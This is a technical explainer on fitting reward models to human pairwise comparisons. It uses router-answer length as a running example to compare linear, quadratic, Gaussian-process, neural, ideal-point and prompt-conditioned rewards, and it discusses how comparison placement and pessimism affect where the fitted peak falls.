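Ten users each answered 50 comparisons. Three reward models each learned from a different 15 of these comparisons, and the researchers tested the models' predictions on the remaining five, which they had generated at random. The robot then performed each model's highest-scoring shot, and the user rated each shot from 1 to 9.

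| Reward | Choice of comparisons | Accuracy on test pairs | Rating of the best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | information gain | 74% ± 4 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Linear | information gain | 62% ± 7 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |
| Gaussian process | random | 62% ± 6 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. The accuracies are rough because there were only 50 test comparisons across all the users. Even so, the Gaussian process with chosen comparisons was significantly better than either alternative on both measures.

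The two weaker models had the same accuracy, but users rated the Gaussian process's shot 1.7 points higher. Ten users are too few to support a firm conclusion, but one would expect such a gap, because a linear reward can predict many ordinary comparisons correctly, as it did for short router answers, and still fail to identify the best item.

Bıyık and colleagues suggest that a linear reward might need the distance to every target as a feature in order to match the Gaussian process. That would mean eight features instead of two, and someone would have to measure where the targets are. A simpler option is to add the squares of speed and angle and their product, for five features in total. The reward could then peak at any one target, but the scores of the other seven would have to follow from their positions relative to that peak, so it usually couldn't fit an arbitrary set of eight scores.

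None of the baselines had squared features, so the study compares a Gaussian process with a rather weak linear reward. It is good evidence against a weighted sum of raw speed and angle, but it leaves open whether five features would have been enough to find each user's favourite target.

### Simulated users and the cost of flexibility

The same limitation applies to the simulations. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the work, uses simulated users for three tasks: driving (four features), throwing an object into a basket (two) and swimming (ten). In the comparison with a linear model, the users' true rewards were either linear or degree-two polynomials. A linear model could have represented the polynomials exactly if its features had also included the squares and products of the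 original ones.

When the true reward was polynomial, the Gaussian process learned it better than the linear model, whose accuracy varied widely between runs depending on how close to linear the true reward was. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster. The Gaussian process caught up in driving and throwing but was still behind in swimming after 200 comparisons.

Bıyık and colleagues attribute the difficulty to having ten features. If each feature's range is wide enough to contain three regions, and a comparison in one region provides little information about the others, the number of regions to learn about grows from three with one feature to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, with ten. The linear reward avoids this because a comparison in any region provides information about every other region.

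The method is also slow. Choosing each comparison took over 80 seconds, even from a prepared set of 1,000 trajectories. The matrix K has a row for every compared item, and the time to invert it grows with the cube of its size, so doubling the number of comparisons makes the inversion take about eight times as long.

For someone who only needs the best item, most of this work is unnecessary. The longer paper adds a variant that always includes the current best guess in each pair, which avoids comparisons involving items already predicted to be poor. This reduced the time per comparison to 0.12 seconds. The researchers tested the variant on true rewards drawn at random from the Gaussian process prior. In the driving task, it found good trajectories sooner, but the original method eventually found better ones, probably because it explored more widely. In the swimming task, the variant stayed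 ahead for all 200 comparisons.

### A best speed that depends on the police

An earlier method, from Levine, Popović and Koltun's *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, learns the reward from demonstrations instead of comparisons. It assumes that an expert is more likely to take actions that lead to more reward, and looks for a reward that explains the expert's actions. It learns a weight for each feature in its kernel along with the reward, so features that don't matter have little effect.

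One of their tests involves a preference whose peak moves. A simulated driver on a three-lane highway goes as fast as possible, up to four times the speed of traffic, but avoids exceeding twice the speed of traffic within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. The best speed near the police is therefore about half the best speed on an open road.

The main baseline was a linear reward. In one version of the test, it had yes-or-no features such as whether a police vehicle was within a certain distance. These work like the bins for answer length, so the reward could already be nonlinear in each distance. This linear reward did only modestly worse than the Gaussian process on the roads it learned from, but much worse on new random roads. Separate curves for speed and distance to the police cannot make the best speed depend on that distance. A developer could solve this by adding a feature for driving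 fast near the police, but would have to know in advance that the combination matters. When the features were continuous distances, the linear reward had difficulty even on the roads it learned from.

Another test involved moving around a 32-by-32 grid of coloured objects. Standing near an object of one colour was good if an object of a second colour was also close, and bad otherwise. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the rewards learned by the Gaussian process worked as well as the true one, but the linear reward did not.

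Levine and colleagues acknowledge choosing tasks that are hard for linear rewards, and they expect linear methods to do about as well as their own when someone already knows the right features. Learning the kernel also makes the fitting problem non-convex, and with one of their kernels they had to restart the search from several random points to find a good solution reliably.

They used only the average reward on new roads, but suggest that a cautious driver could also avoid situations where the reward is very uncertain. For a language model, the equivalent would be to avoid answer lengths that nobody has judged.

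### Neural networks learn their own features

A small neural reward model has much in common with a spline. Most networks contain units that compute max(0, x), called ReLUs. With two of them and length as the only input, the reward could be

r = w₁ × max(0, l) + w₂ × max(0, l − k).

For positive lengths, this is the straight-line spline with one knot, except that training can also move the knot k. From router answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens, the network could learn k = 2, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −2, which give a tent-shaped reward that peaks at 200 tokens. The last step is still a weighted sum, but the network has learned one of the features being summed.

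This freedom makes the loss non-convex. Suppose training starts with k at 400 tokens and no answer in the data exceeds 300. The second unit then outputs zero for every answer, so small changes to k or w₂ don't affect the loss, and ordinary gradient descent never moves them. The reward remains a straight line through the origin, even though the right values of k and w₂ would fit the data perfectly. Larger networks have many units with different starting points, so they are less likely to fail this way.

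A network can also combine several inputs. One unit might respond only to high speed near a police vehicle, or to answer length when the question needs only one fact. Large reward models read text and don't receive length as a separate number, but their internal features can reflect it, so the score can rise and then fall as the answer gets longer, even though the final layer is linear.

Bıyık and colleagues say that neural rewards typically need tens of thousands of comparisons. Christiano and colleagues needed only 900 for the backflip, but even that is far more than the 15 that were enough for mini-golf.

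### Fitting only the last layer

To save data and computation, a developer can freeze a pretrained network and fit only the last layer to the comparisons. Each answer's features then need to be computed only once. The reward is linear in these features, so the loss is convex again.

But training can no longer create a feature, so the reward can have a peak only if some weighted sum of the existing features has one. This does not require any single feature to peak. Suppose that two frozen features depend on length as

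f₁ = l / (1 + l) and f₂ = l / (4 + l).

Both f₁ and f₂ only rise with length, though f₁ levels off sooner. The reward 48f₁ − 52.5f₂ still reproduces all three router win rates exactly and peaks at 175 tokens.

The peak comes from subtracting one large number from another. At 200 tokens, the two terms are 32 and 17.5, and the total is only 1 higher than at 100 or 300 tokens. A penalty on large weights during fitting would shrink both terms and could easily flatten the peak. If the frozen network had represented length by only one of these features, no weight on it could have produced a peak.

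When a frozen model shows no peak, the cause may be the features or the penalty rather than people's preferences. A developer can check by adding length and squared length to the features. If predictions on held-out comparisons improve, the original features didn't represent length well enough.

### Linear and neural rewards on the same features

Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, fitted both kinds of reward on learned features. Their robot finds objects around a room and signals what it is doing through videos, sounds and head movements. First, 25 people designed signals by browsing thousands of options. The researchers then used their method, CLEA, to train networks that give similar features to the options a person tried out and different features to the ones that person ignored. Another 42 people then ranked signals, and the researchers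 fitted rewards to each person's rankings.

The neural reward was scored on how often it predicted held-out choices, and the linear reward on how well its weights aligned with the person's presumed preference. Because these measures differ, the scores don't show which kind of reward is better. The choice of reward did affect which features worked best. For sounds, the neural reward was most accurate with CLEA plus an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input), while the linear reward did best with CLEA plus a different kind of autoencoder, whatever the number of features.

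The linear results also depended heavily on the features. With eight features for sounds, the alignment score was 0.44 for the best CLEA version, 0.27 for a large pretrained audio model and about zero for an untrained network. Someone who plans to fit only a last layer should therefore test several frozen networks.

Their definition of alignment fits preferences with a peak poorly, though. They take the features of a person's favourite signal as that person's true weights. A linear reward with those weights would score a signal with every feature doubled twice as high as the favourite, even though the person may have liked the favourite because no feature was too strong.

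Sun and colleagues fitted rewards on frozen language-model features for about 12,000 combinations of models, data and settings. They compared a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss with two classifiers, a neural network and a collection of decision trees. All three are non-linear, so the comparison doesn't measure what non-linearity adds. The classifiers generally selected better answers in best-of-500, but the Bradley-Terry network did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

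Decision trees split each feature at thresholds, which amounts to bins with learned edges, so they can represent a peak in length. However, a tree trained as a classifier predicts whether an answer won its comparison without considering the opponent, so uneven pairings can skew its scores. Suppose people compare 50-token router answers only with 600-token ones, and 200-token answers only with 100-token ones. If the 50-token answers win almost every time and the 200-token ones win 73% of the time, a classifier that sees only length would give the 50-token answers a higher score. Giving every length a similar mix of opponents avoids this.

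Sun and colleagues also prove that a neural reward on fixed features converges to the true one as comparisons accumulate, under certain smoothness conditions. Leaving out logarithmic factors, and in the simplest case, their error bound shrinks in proportion to

n^(−a/(a + d)),

where n is the number of comparisons, d the number of features and a the smoothness of the reward. With a = 2 and length as the only feature, eight times as many comparisons reduce the bound to a quarter. With 1,000 features, halving it would take about 2⁵⁰¹ times as many. If neural rewards on large embeddings work with realistic amounts of data, it must be because real preferences are much simpler than this theorem allows for.

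### Outside the data

Two reward functions can give the same values for every length that people compared but very different values for longer answers. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks on various functions and examined their predictions beyond the training range. Along any line outward from the origin, the predictions became almost linear soon after leaving that range, with an R² above 0.99. The networks could fit a quadratic within the training range but did not continue its curve outside it.

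They also prove that the predictions of a very wide two-layer network trained with squared loss approach a straight line. The theorem doesn't cover the comparison loss that reward models use, but any ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so its predictions must eventually become straight whatever the loss. The experiments suggest that this happens almost immediately.

The table below applies this to the router question. Each entry is the score of a 600-token answer relative to that of the best length in the data. The Gaussian process has 20 comparisons of each pair, as before, and the other rewards have unlimited data. The ReLU row assumes that the network joins the scores at the observed lengths with straight lines and extends the last line.

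| Reward | Data at 100, 200 and 300 tokens | Data at 50, 100 and 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | −16 | −15.75 |
| Linear | 0 | +9 |
| Length and squared length | −16 | −15.75 |
| Bins or decision trees | −1 | 0 |
| Gaussian process | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| ReLU network | −4 | +6.75 |

When the data include only lengths below the peak, the ReLU network makes nearly the same mistake as the linear reward. Its flexibility does not help, because no comparison in the data shows that longer answers can be worse.

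The quadratic looks perfect only because the true quality is quadratic. For the users who skim everything after 200 tokens, the quadratic with the false peak at 281 tokens scores a 600-token answer about 6 points below that peak, although these users don't mind the extra text. The right-hand column also leaves out estimation error, which is a serious problem in practice. With 100 comparisons of the short answers, the curvature has a standard error of about 1.1. If the slope at 100 tokens stays fixed, an error of that size changes the score at 600 tokens by 27 points relative to the score at 150 tokens.

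The Gaussian process also has a peak in the right-hand column, at about 185 tokens, but it is close to 200 only by accident. The mean is above zero at 150 tokens and must eventually return to zero, so it would peak somewhere beyond the data even if people always preferred longer answers. A developer should trust a Gaussian process's peak only if the comparisons include lengths on both sides of it.

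Xu and colleagues recommend building the right non-linearity into a network's inputs or structure. In their tests, a two-layer network whose units squared their input extrapolated a quadratic successfully, but a four-layer version did not. For answer length, a developer could supply squared length as an input. The developer would then be choosing the reward's shape, which using a network was supposed to avoid, but only for lengths with no data, where someone has to choose a shape anyway.

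The straight-line result applies most directly to networks that receive length as a number. A longer text doesn't necessarily move a language model's internal features further in one direction. Sun and colleagues also assume features scaled to between 0 and 1, which bounds the score of any fixed network. How a large reward model scores very long answers should therefore be measured on the model itself.

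| Reward | Comparisons needed | Readability | Outside the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in length | about 100 for a clear weight on short router answers | one weight | continues in a straight line |
| Length and squared length | about 500 to establish the curvature on the same answers | two weights, which give the peak | plunges, or soars if the curvature has the wrong sign |
| Straight-line spline | more with every knot | easy to plot | continues with its last slope |
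| Gaussian process | 15 chosen ones for two features, over 200 for ten | easy to plot for one or two features, with its uncertainty | returns to the prior mean |
| Last layer on frozen features | depends on the number and quality of the features | poor, since the features have no names | depends on the frozen network |
| ReLU network | from hundreds to tens of thousands | only through tests | soon becomes a straight line |

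## When the best length depends on the question or the person

The router example has one question, and everyone who asks it wants the same length. A real reward model scores answers to thousands of questions for thousands of people. A flexible enough network can learn that the best length varies with the question and the person, but if the peak is quadratic, a much simpler reward is enough.

### One curve for two questions

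Suppose users ask two questions equally often. "Which light shows that the router is online?" has a best length of 100 tokens, and "How do I set up a separate network for guests?" has a best length of 500. Their quality functions are −(l − 1)² and −(l − 5)², and the average of the two is

½[−(l − 1)² − (l − 5)²] = −(l − 3)² − 4.

This average peaks at 300 tokens, which is wrong for both questions. 98% of people would choose a 100-token answer over a 300-token one on the first question, and 98% would choose a 500-token answer over a 300-token one on the second.

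If the developer has to pick one length for everything, 300 tokens is the best choice, and it loses 4 points per answer. Always writing 100 tokens would lose 8 on average. For quality functions of this shape, the best single length is the mean of the individual best lengths, and the average loss is their variance. Here the standard deviation is 200 tokens, or 2 in units of 100 tokens, so the average loss is 2² = 4 points. If the standard deviation were only 50 tokens, the average loss would be 0.25 points, and one curve might be good enough.

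Fitting one quadratic reward to the pooled comparisons also makes the peak too shallow. With pairs 100 tokens apart and midpoints of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens on both questions, the fitted peak is at 300 tokens and the curvature is 0.24 instead of 1. At a midpoint of 300, for example, 2% of people choose the longer answer to the first question and 98% choose it for the second, so the average across the two questions is 50%.

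### Letting the prompt set the length weight

Let L(x) be the best length for prompt x. Then

−(l − L(x))² = −l² + 2L(x) × l − L(x)².

Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. The first term is the same for every prompt. Only the weight on length, 2L(x), has to change. With a curvature of c instead of 1, the reward is

r = −c × l² + w(x) × l,

and it peaks at w(x)/(2c). The developer therefore needs one number per prompt, not a new curve.

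For the two questions above, let z be 1 if the user asks for instructions and 0 otherwise. The reward −l² + 2l + 8zl peaks at 100 tokens when z is 0 and at 500 when z is 1. It is linear in l², l and z × l, so the loss is still convex. Adding z as a feature on its own would not change any prediction, because it changes the scores of both answers equally. To affect a prediction, z must be multiplied by some property of the answer.

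With many different prompts, w(x) can be a weighted sum of prompt features or the output of a network that takes the prompt as input. Either way, what the model learns from one prompt carries over to similar ones, which is essential if the dataset has only one pair for each prompt. The estimates of L(x) can be rough. If they are typically off by 100 tokens, the average penalty is 1 point, compared with 4 for a single curve.

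The assumption that both kinds of question share the same curvature may well be wrong. It implies that 100 unnecessary tokens do the same harm in an answer that should have 100 tokens as in one that should have 500. If the developer used the logarithm of length instead, the harm would depend on the ratio of the answer's length to the best length, so doubling an answer from its best length would do the same harm on every question. The developer could also add z × l² as a feature, which lets the curvature differ between the two kinds of question.

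The data must include pairs with a range of midpoints for each kind of question. With this reward, the log-odds of choosing the longer answer are w(x) − 2cm per 100 tokens of difference in length. If every pair for the first question has a midpoint of 100 tokens and every pair for the second has a midpoint of 500, people split evenly on all of them. A reward with c = 0 and w(x) = 0 then fits perfectly, but it has no peak for either question.

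### The same algebra for people

People also disagree about the same question. Let f be the list of an answer's features and a the list of feature values that a particular person likes best. If that person's reward falls with the squared distance between the two, then

−|f − a|² = 2a·f − |f|² − |a|².

Here a·f multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results, and |f|² is the sum of the squared features. When one person compares two answers, |a|² is the same for both, so it cancels. This leaves a personal linear reward, 2a·f, minus |f|², which is computed the same way for everyone.

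If length is the only feature, someone who wants 100 tokens has the reward 2l − l², and someone who wants 300 has 6l − l², where l is length in hundreds of tokens. Without the shared −l² term, these become 2l and 6l, which keep rising as answers get longer. A personal weight on each feature therefore cannot represent people with different best lengths unless the model also includes the squared features.

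The exception is when |f|² is the same for every answer. The shared term then cancels too, and the personal linear reward ranks answers exactly as the distance does. Developers often rescale feature lists so that this holds. Rescaling length alone would turn every length into 1, but two features can place lengths around a circle. Suppose each 100 tokens corresponds to an angle of 30 degrees, and the features are the cosine and sine of that angle. For someone who wants 200 tokens, a is the point at 60 degrees, and a·f is the cosine of the angle between the answer and that point. It is 1 at 200 tokens, 0.87 at 100 and 300, and −0.5 at 600. This reward is linear in its two features but still peaks at 200 tokens, because the features are nonlinear functions of length.

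Pooling people causes the same problem as pooling questions. The router users split evenly between 100 and 300 tokens because they all want 200. If half of them wanted 100 tokens and half wanted 300, they would still split evenly. The two groups would differ on other pairs. For example, 73% of the unanimous users choose 200 tokens over 100, but only 61% of the divided users do. Even so, a single reward fitted to the divided users would have a shallow peak at 200, which is nobody's favourite. The developer has to know which choices came from the same person to discover the disagreement.

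### Coombs's model and PAL

The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed the ideal-point model in 1950, and researchers in conjoint analysis later adopted it. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) describes a probabilistic version, in which the choice between two items becomes more predictable as the difference between their squared distances from the ideal point grows. If the logistic function converts that difference into a probability, this is the Bradley-Terry model with the negative squared distance as the reward. The router question is an example with one feature and an ideal point of 200 tokens.

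The published version of the same work, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), turns this into PAL (for "pluralistic alignment"), a reward model for people who disagree. A small neural network, shared by everyone, maps the features that a pretrained model computes for a prompt and an answer to new features, in which distance should reflect how similar two answers seem to people. Each person's ideal point is a weighted average of K shared prototypes, with positive weights that add up to one. With two prototypes, the only number specific to a person is the position of their ideal point on the line between the two.

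One variant, PAL-A, uses the squared distance to the ideal point. The other, PAL-B, multiplies the answer's features by a preferred direction, which depends on both the person and the prompt. PAL-B also rescales the features so that |f|² is always 1. By the algebra above, this makes it an ideal-point model too, although it looks like a personal linear reward.

To add a new person, the developer keeps the network and the prototypes and fits only the weights. Chen and colleagues prove that this saves data in a simplified, linear version of PAL-A. Once enough people have contributed, the number of comparisons needed from each person grows with K, rather than with the number of features as in an earlier result. Their proof uses the same expansion into a shared quadratic term and a personal linear one.

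The PAL experiments used summaries of Reddit posts, from a version of the dataset in which a majority prefers longer summaries and a minority prefers shorter ones. The main baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model but still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption. Another baseline was a personalised form of DPO. PAL-B used two prototypes and received ten comparisons from each new person.

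| Model | Accuracy, people in the training data | Accuracy, new people |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one preference for everyone | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Personalised DPO, five clusters | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| PAL-B on frozen features | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| PAL-B, whole model trained | 92.8% | 91.6% |

With 20 comparisons, PAL predicted new people's choices about as well as those of people in the training data. Its lead of more than 36 percentage points over personalised DPO on new people is less surprising than it looks, because personalised DPO treats all new people alike. The experiment is stronger evidence for asking new people a few questions than for using ideal points.

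On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between generated images, PAL-B was 70.5% accurate on test images that did not overlap with the training data of PickScore, an existing reward model for images. PickScore was 68.0% accurate on the same images, and PAL-B trained about 6 million parameters instead of nearly a billion. Chen and colleagues say that a single prototype is enough to beat PickScore, so personalisation can't explain much of the improvement. They suspect that strict instructions to annotators had removed most of the disagreement from datasets like this one, so they created disagreement by adding colour filters to some of the images, with one group of people preferring red and the other blue. At the highest share of filtered images, PAL-B reached 95.2%, against 75.4% for a reward model that used one preference for everyone.

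### Differences between people or peaks?

None of these experiments tests whether anyone's preference has a peak. In the Reddit data, each person wants either longer summaries or shorter ones, so a positive weight on length for the majority and a negative weight for the minority would represent their preferences. Weights of opposite sign would also represent the preferences for red and blue.

The simulations come closer to showing that the distance matters. Chen and colleagues generated artificial people with ideal points, so their preferences do have peaks, and found that PAL-A was about 7 percentage points more accurate with several prototypes than with one. But both models are ideal-point models. Showing that the distance matters would require comparing PAL-A with a personal linear reward that lacks the shared quadratic term. The image results don't settle this either. PAL-B was more accurate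 than PAL-A on the first version of Pick-a-Pic (71.1% to 69.3%), but it also has a preferred direction that changes with the prompt.

People with preferences between the two extremes would provide a better test. Suppose one prototype has an ideal length of 100 tokens and another has an ideal length of 500. In an ideal-point model with length as its feature, someone halfway between them wants 300 tokens. In a linear model whose prototypes have weights of −1 and +1 on length, someone halfway has a weight of zero and so no preference about length. People who consistently choose 300 tokens over both 100 and 500 would be good evidence for the ideal-point model, but the Reddit dataset has only the two extreme groups.

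PAL-A also can't represent anyone whose best length is 50 or 700 tokens with these two prototypes, because a weighted average can't lie outside them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails for new users outside the range of the learned prototypes.

### Reweighting length by prompt

For differences between questions, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, propose adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM). They argue that earlier corrections for length bias reduce accuracy because they suppress length on every question, including those where people have good reason to want more detail. Their reward is

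r = q(x, y) + p(x) × s(x, y),

where q scores the quality of answer y to prompt x, s scores its length, and p decides from the prompt alone how much the length score should count. All three are linear layers on top of the same language model. During training, one penalty reduces the correlation of q with the number of tokens and increases that of s. Another pushes the weights of the two layers to be orthogonal, so that they use different information.

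They started from Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, and trained it on WebGPT, a dataset of human choices between answers to open-ended questions. They compared the result with an ordinary reward model, another trained on data rebalanced so that longer and shorter answers win equally often, and ODIN, which learns a separate length score and then discards it.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when people chose the longer answer | Errors when people chose the shorter answer | Correlation of score with length |
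|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 0.51 |
| Rebalanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | −0.11 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | −0.07 |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | −0.02 |

ALBM was the only correction that didn't reduce accuracy here, though it beat the ordinary model by only one point. It also beat the ordinary model on a dataset of conversations (65.1% to 63.4%), but it did worse than the ordinary model on a dataset of programming questions (59.1% to 60.7%) and when the starting model was Llama-3-8B or the larger Vicuna. It beat the other two corrections every time.

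They then trained language models with each of the four rewards. The average answer was 261 tokens long with the ordinary reward, 228 with ALBM, 206 with ODIN and 125 with the rebalanced data. With GPT-4o as the judge, the ALBM answers beat those from the ordinary reward 37% of the time, lost 28% of the time, and tied the rest.

Bu and colleagues call a question "length-sensitive" if people chose the longer of two answers and "length-neutral" if they chose the shorter one. The label therefore depends on which answers were compared. If people prefer a 200-token router answer to both a 50-token one and a 600-token one, the question counts as length-sensitive in the first comparison and length-neutral in the second. A single best length would produce both labels for the same question, so the table can't show that ALBM has learned which questions need long answers.

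Their better evidence comes from four categories of question, including baking and legal advice. They lengthened the preferred answers and shortened the rejected ones, then did the reverse, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. ALBM's dependence on length varied between categories roughly as the correlation between length and human ratings did. Four categories are not many, but the experiment does at least test whether the influence of length depends on the question.

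The formula resembles −c × l² + w(x) × l without the squared term. If s were proportional to length and q didn't depend on length, the best answer to any prompt would be the longest or the shortest available. A peak would have to come from q or from a curve in s. The training penalty allows this because it targets only linear correlation. Router answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens have qualities of −1, 0 and −1, which have zero correlation with length, so q could learn this peak without being penalized. Bu and colleagues report only correlations and accuracies, so it is unknown whether q does this in practice.

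### Training on explicit length requests

A reward model can have a different best length for each question only if its scores depend on the question. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained six reward models on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-ranked answers, and found that the prompt had little effect on which answer the models preferred. When they replaced each test prompt with the words "empty prompt" or with an unrelated prompt, the models still picked the same answer 85% to 92% of the time. The models also performed at about chance in identifying which of two answers with the same content obeyed a word limit in the prompt.

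The obvious fix is to add word limits to the training prompts and reward the answers that obey them. Models trained this way quickly learned to follow the limits but became worse at judging content. Cai and colleagues instead keep the answer fixed and compare two prompts. Suppose someone preferred a 300-word answer about the router to a 100-word one. This produces two new training examples:

- The 300-word answer should score higher with the original question than with a version that asks for 200 words or less.
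- The 100-word answer should score higher with the version that asks for 200 words or less than with the original question.

They add these examples to the ordinary comparisons. To see what the new ones contribute, suppose quality has the form −(l − L(x))². The difference between the scores of one answer under prompts x and x′ is

2(L(x) − L(x′)) × l − L(x)² + L(x′)².

The term −l² cancels, as does anything else that depends only on the answer, such as a general preference for long answers. So the model can reduce its loss on these examples only by using the prompt.

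The second kind of example turned out to be necessary, although it assumes that an answer becomes better when someone asks for a limit it already meets, which isn't obviously true. Without these examples, the model learned to lower the score whenever the prompt contained a limit, even if the answer met it. For a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving out the second kind reduced accuracy from 72% to 52%, and leaving out the first reduced it to 59%.

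These accuracies come from a test set in which GPT-4o rewrote each pair twice with the same content, so that the preferred answer was shorter in one version and longer in the other. A model that always picks the longer answer would therefore get 50%. Across the six models, ordinary training gave 54% to 61%, ODIN 56% to 68%, and the new method 70% to 73%. This is a much bigger improvement than ALBM's, but the test was designed to favor models that ignore length.

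Cai and colleagues also adapted the method to DPO and compared the resulting models with the original models. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the new model gave the better answer 64% of the time, compared with 43% for ordinary DPO. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 45% and 28%, so the method reduced the damage from training without clearly improving on the original model. The method roughly doubles the number of training pairs, and they tested it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

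The limits in the training data are all one-sided, either "or less" or "or more". Answers of 20 words and 190 words both satisfy a limit of 200 words or less, so a reward that matches such requests perfectly has a step at the limit and no peak. Aggarwal and Welleck's requests for an exact number of tokens come closer to specifying a best length.

When the prompt has no limit, Cai and colleagues want length to have no effect on the score. In one test, they had each preferred answer rewritten at three lengths with the same content and counted smaller changes in score as better. That goal is right if length matters only when the prompt mentions it. But a person whose router has stopped working is unlikely to state a word limit, even if some lengths would suit them better than others. For questions like that, the developer has to estimate L(x) from people's choices between answers of different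 lengths.

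## Collecting comparisons that locate the peak

A reward with a squared term, a spline or a neural network can represent a best length of 200 tokens, but the comparisons still have to locate it. If every answer in the data is shorter than 200 tokens, sampling noise can move the fitted peak by hundreds of tokens.

### How noise moves the peak

Suppose the developer fits a reward with length and squared-length terms to comparisons of router answers of 50, 100 and 150 tokens, using only the adjacent pairs. In truth, 77.7% of people choose the 100-token answer over the 50-token one, and 67.9% choose the 150-token answer over the 100-token one. A fit to those exact shares would put the peak at 200 tokens.

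Now suppose the developer observes 75% and 72%. These errors are small. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the standard errors are 4.2 and 4.7 percentage points, so both shares are within one standard error of the truth. In log-odds per 100 tokens, they come to 2.20 at a midpoint of 75 tokens and 1.89 at a midpoint of 125. The line through these two points falls by only 0.31 over 50 tokens, so it reaches zero at

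125 + 50 × 1.89 / 0.31 ≈ 430 tokens.

If both shares had been 74%, the fitted reward would have had no peak. With 100 comparisons of each pair, there is a 6% chance that the fitted curvature has the wrong sign, and about a 22% chance that the fitted reward is still rising at 300 tokens.

The table applies errors of the same size (−2.7 and +4.1 percentage points) to other sets of lengths:

| Lengths compared | True shares choosing the longer answer | Observed shares | Estimated peak |
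|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 100, 150 | 77.7%, 67.9% | 75.0%, 72.0% | about 430 |
| 20, 110, 200 | 91.9%, 69.2% | 89.2%, 73.3% | 238 |
| 150, 200, 250 | 56.2%, 43.8% | 53.5%, 47.9% | 206 |
| 100, 200, 300 | 73.1%, 26.9% | 70.4%, 31.0% | 202 |

Wider spacing helps because the estimated curvature is the change in log-odds between the two pairs, divided by twice the square of the spacing. Doubling the spacing therefore divides the effect of a given error in the log-odds by four. Placement helps because the peak is where the line crosses zero. The developer can interpolate if the midpoints fall on both sides of 200 tokens, but if both fall below 200, the developer has to extend the line, and the effect of any error in its slope grows with the distance. In this example, placement matters more than spacing, since three closely spaced lengths around the peak do better than three widely spaced ones that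 stop at it.

### What theory says about coverage

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a general result of this kind for rewards that are linear in a fixed list of features. Let x be the difference between two answers' features, and let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over the n comparisons in the data. Leaving out constants, their bound on the error in the estimated reward difference between any two answers is proportional to

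√(xᵀΣ⁻¹x / n).

The error is small if many comparisons involve answers that differ in the same way as these two, and large if few do. For the router question with length and squared length as features, √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x) takes these values:

| Answers whose rewards the developer wants to compare | Data at 50, 100 and 150 tokens | Data at 100, 200 and 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens and 50 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
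| 200 tokens and 100 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 600 tokens and 200 | 96 | 16 |

Comparisons between short answers estimate the difference in reward between 100 and 50 tokens almost as precisely as the wider set does, but they are far less precise for the difference between 600 and 200 tokens. To estimate that second difference as precisely as the wider set does, the developer would need 34 times as many comparisons between short answers.

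The bound also gets worse as reward differences grow, because people's choices become too predictable to reveal the size of the difference. A 200-token router answer beats a 600-token one by 16 points, so almost everyone chooses it, and almost everyone would still choose it if the difference were 10 points.

### Choosing cautiously

A developer who always picks the answer with the highest estimated reward is likely to pick one whose reward the data overestimate. Zhu and colleagues construct an example in which more data does not cure this. There are four possible answers with two features:

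| Answer | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

The developer compares A with B many times, but B with C only once. The comparison of B with C favors the worse answer 27% of the time. When it does, the fitted weight on the first feature is positive, and the developer chooses A or B, which are at least one point worse than D. More comparisons of A with B cannot correct this mistake because both have the same value of the first feature, so the average loss stays above 0.1 however many the developer collects.

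They propose pessimism, in which the developer subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from each estimated reward and picks the answer with the highest result. Relative to C, D's reward depends only on the second feature, which the data cover well, while the rewards of A and B depend on the result of one comparison. So with enough data, the pessimistic choice is D. In their simulations of this example, with between 10 and 500 comparisons, the loss of the ordinary choice persisted, while the loss of the pessimistic choice shrank towards zero.

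Their guarantee for the pessimistic choice depends on how well the data cover the best answer relative to a reference answer. They suggest using the most common kind of answer in the data as the reference. The data don't need to cover bad answers. For the router question, the comparisons need to provide good evidence about answers of 200 tokens but very little about answers of 600.

The fitted reward peaks at 430 tokens, where true quality is −5.3. If we subtract two standard errors from each answer's estimated advantage over a 100-token answer, the highest score moves to about 165 tokens, where true quality is −0.12. This pessimism reduces the loss in quality, but it doesn't locate the true peak. If the best length had been 500 tokens, pessimism would probably still have kept answers fairly close to the lengths people had compared.

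For neural rewards, computing this uncertainty may be impractical. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a penalty such as the KL penalty can have a similar effect by keeping the language model's answers within the range of the data. But the KL penalty measures distance from the reference model, not uncertainty about the reward. If the reference model writes 500-token answers and the comparisons only cover answers of up to 150 tokens, a strong KL penalty will keep answers near 500 tokens, a length that nobody has judged.

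### When the form of the reward is wrong

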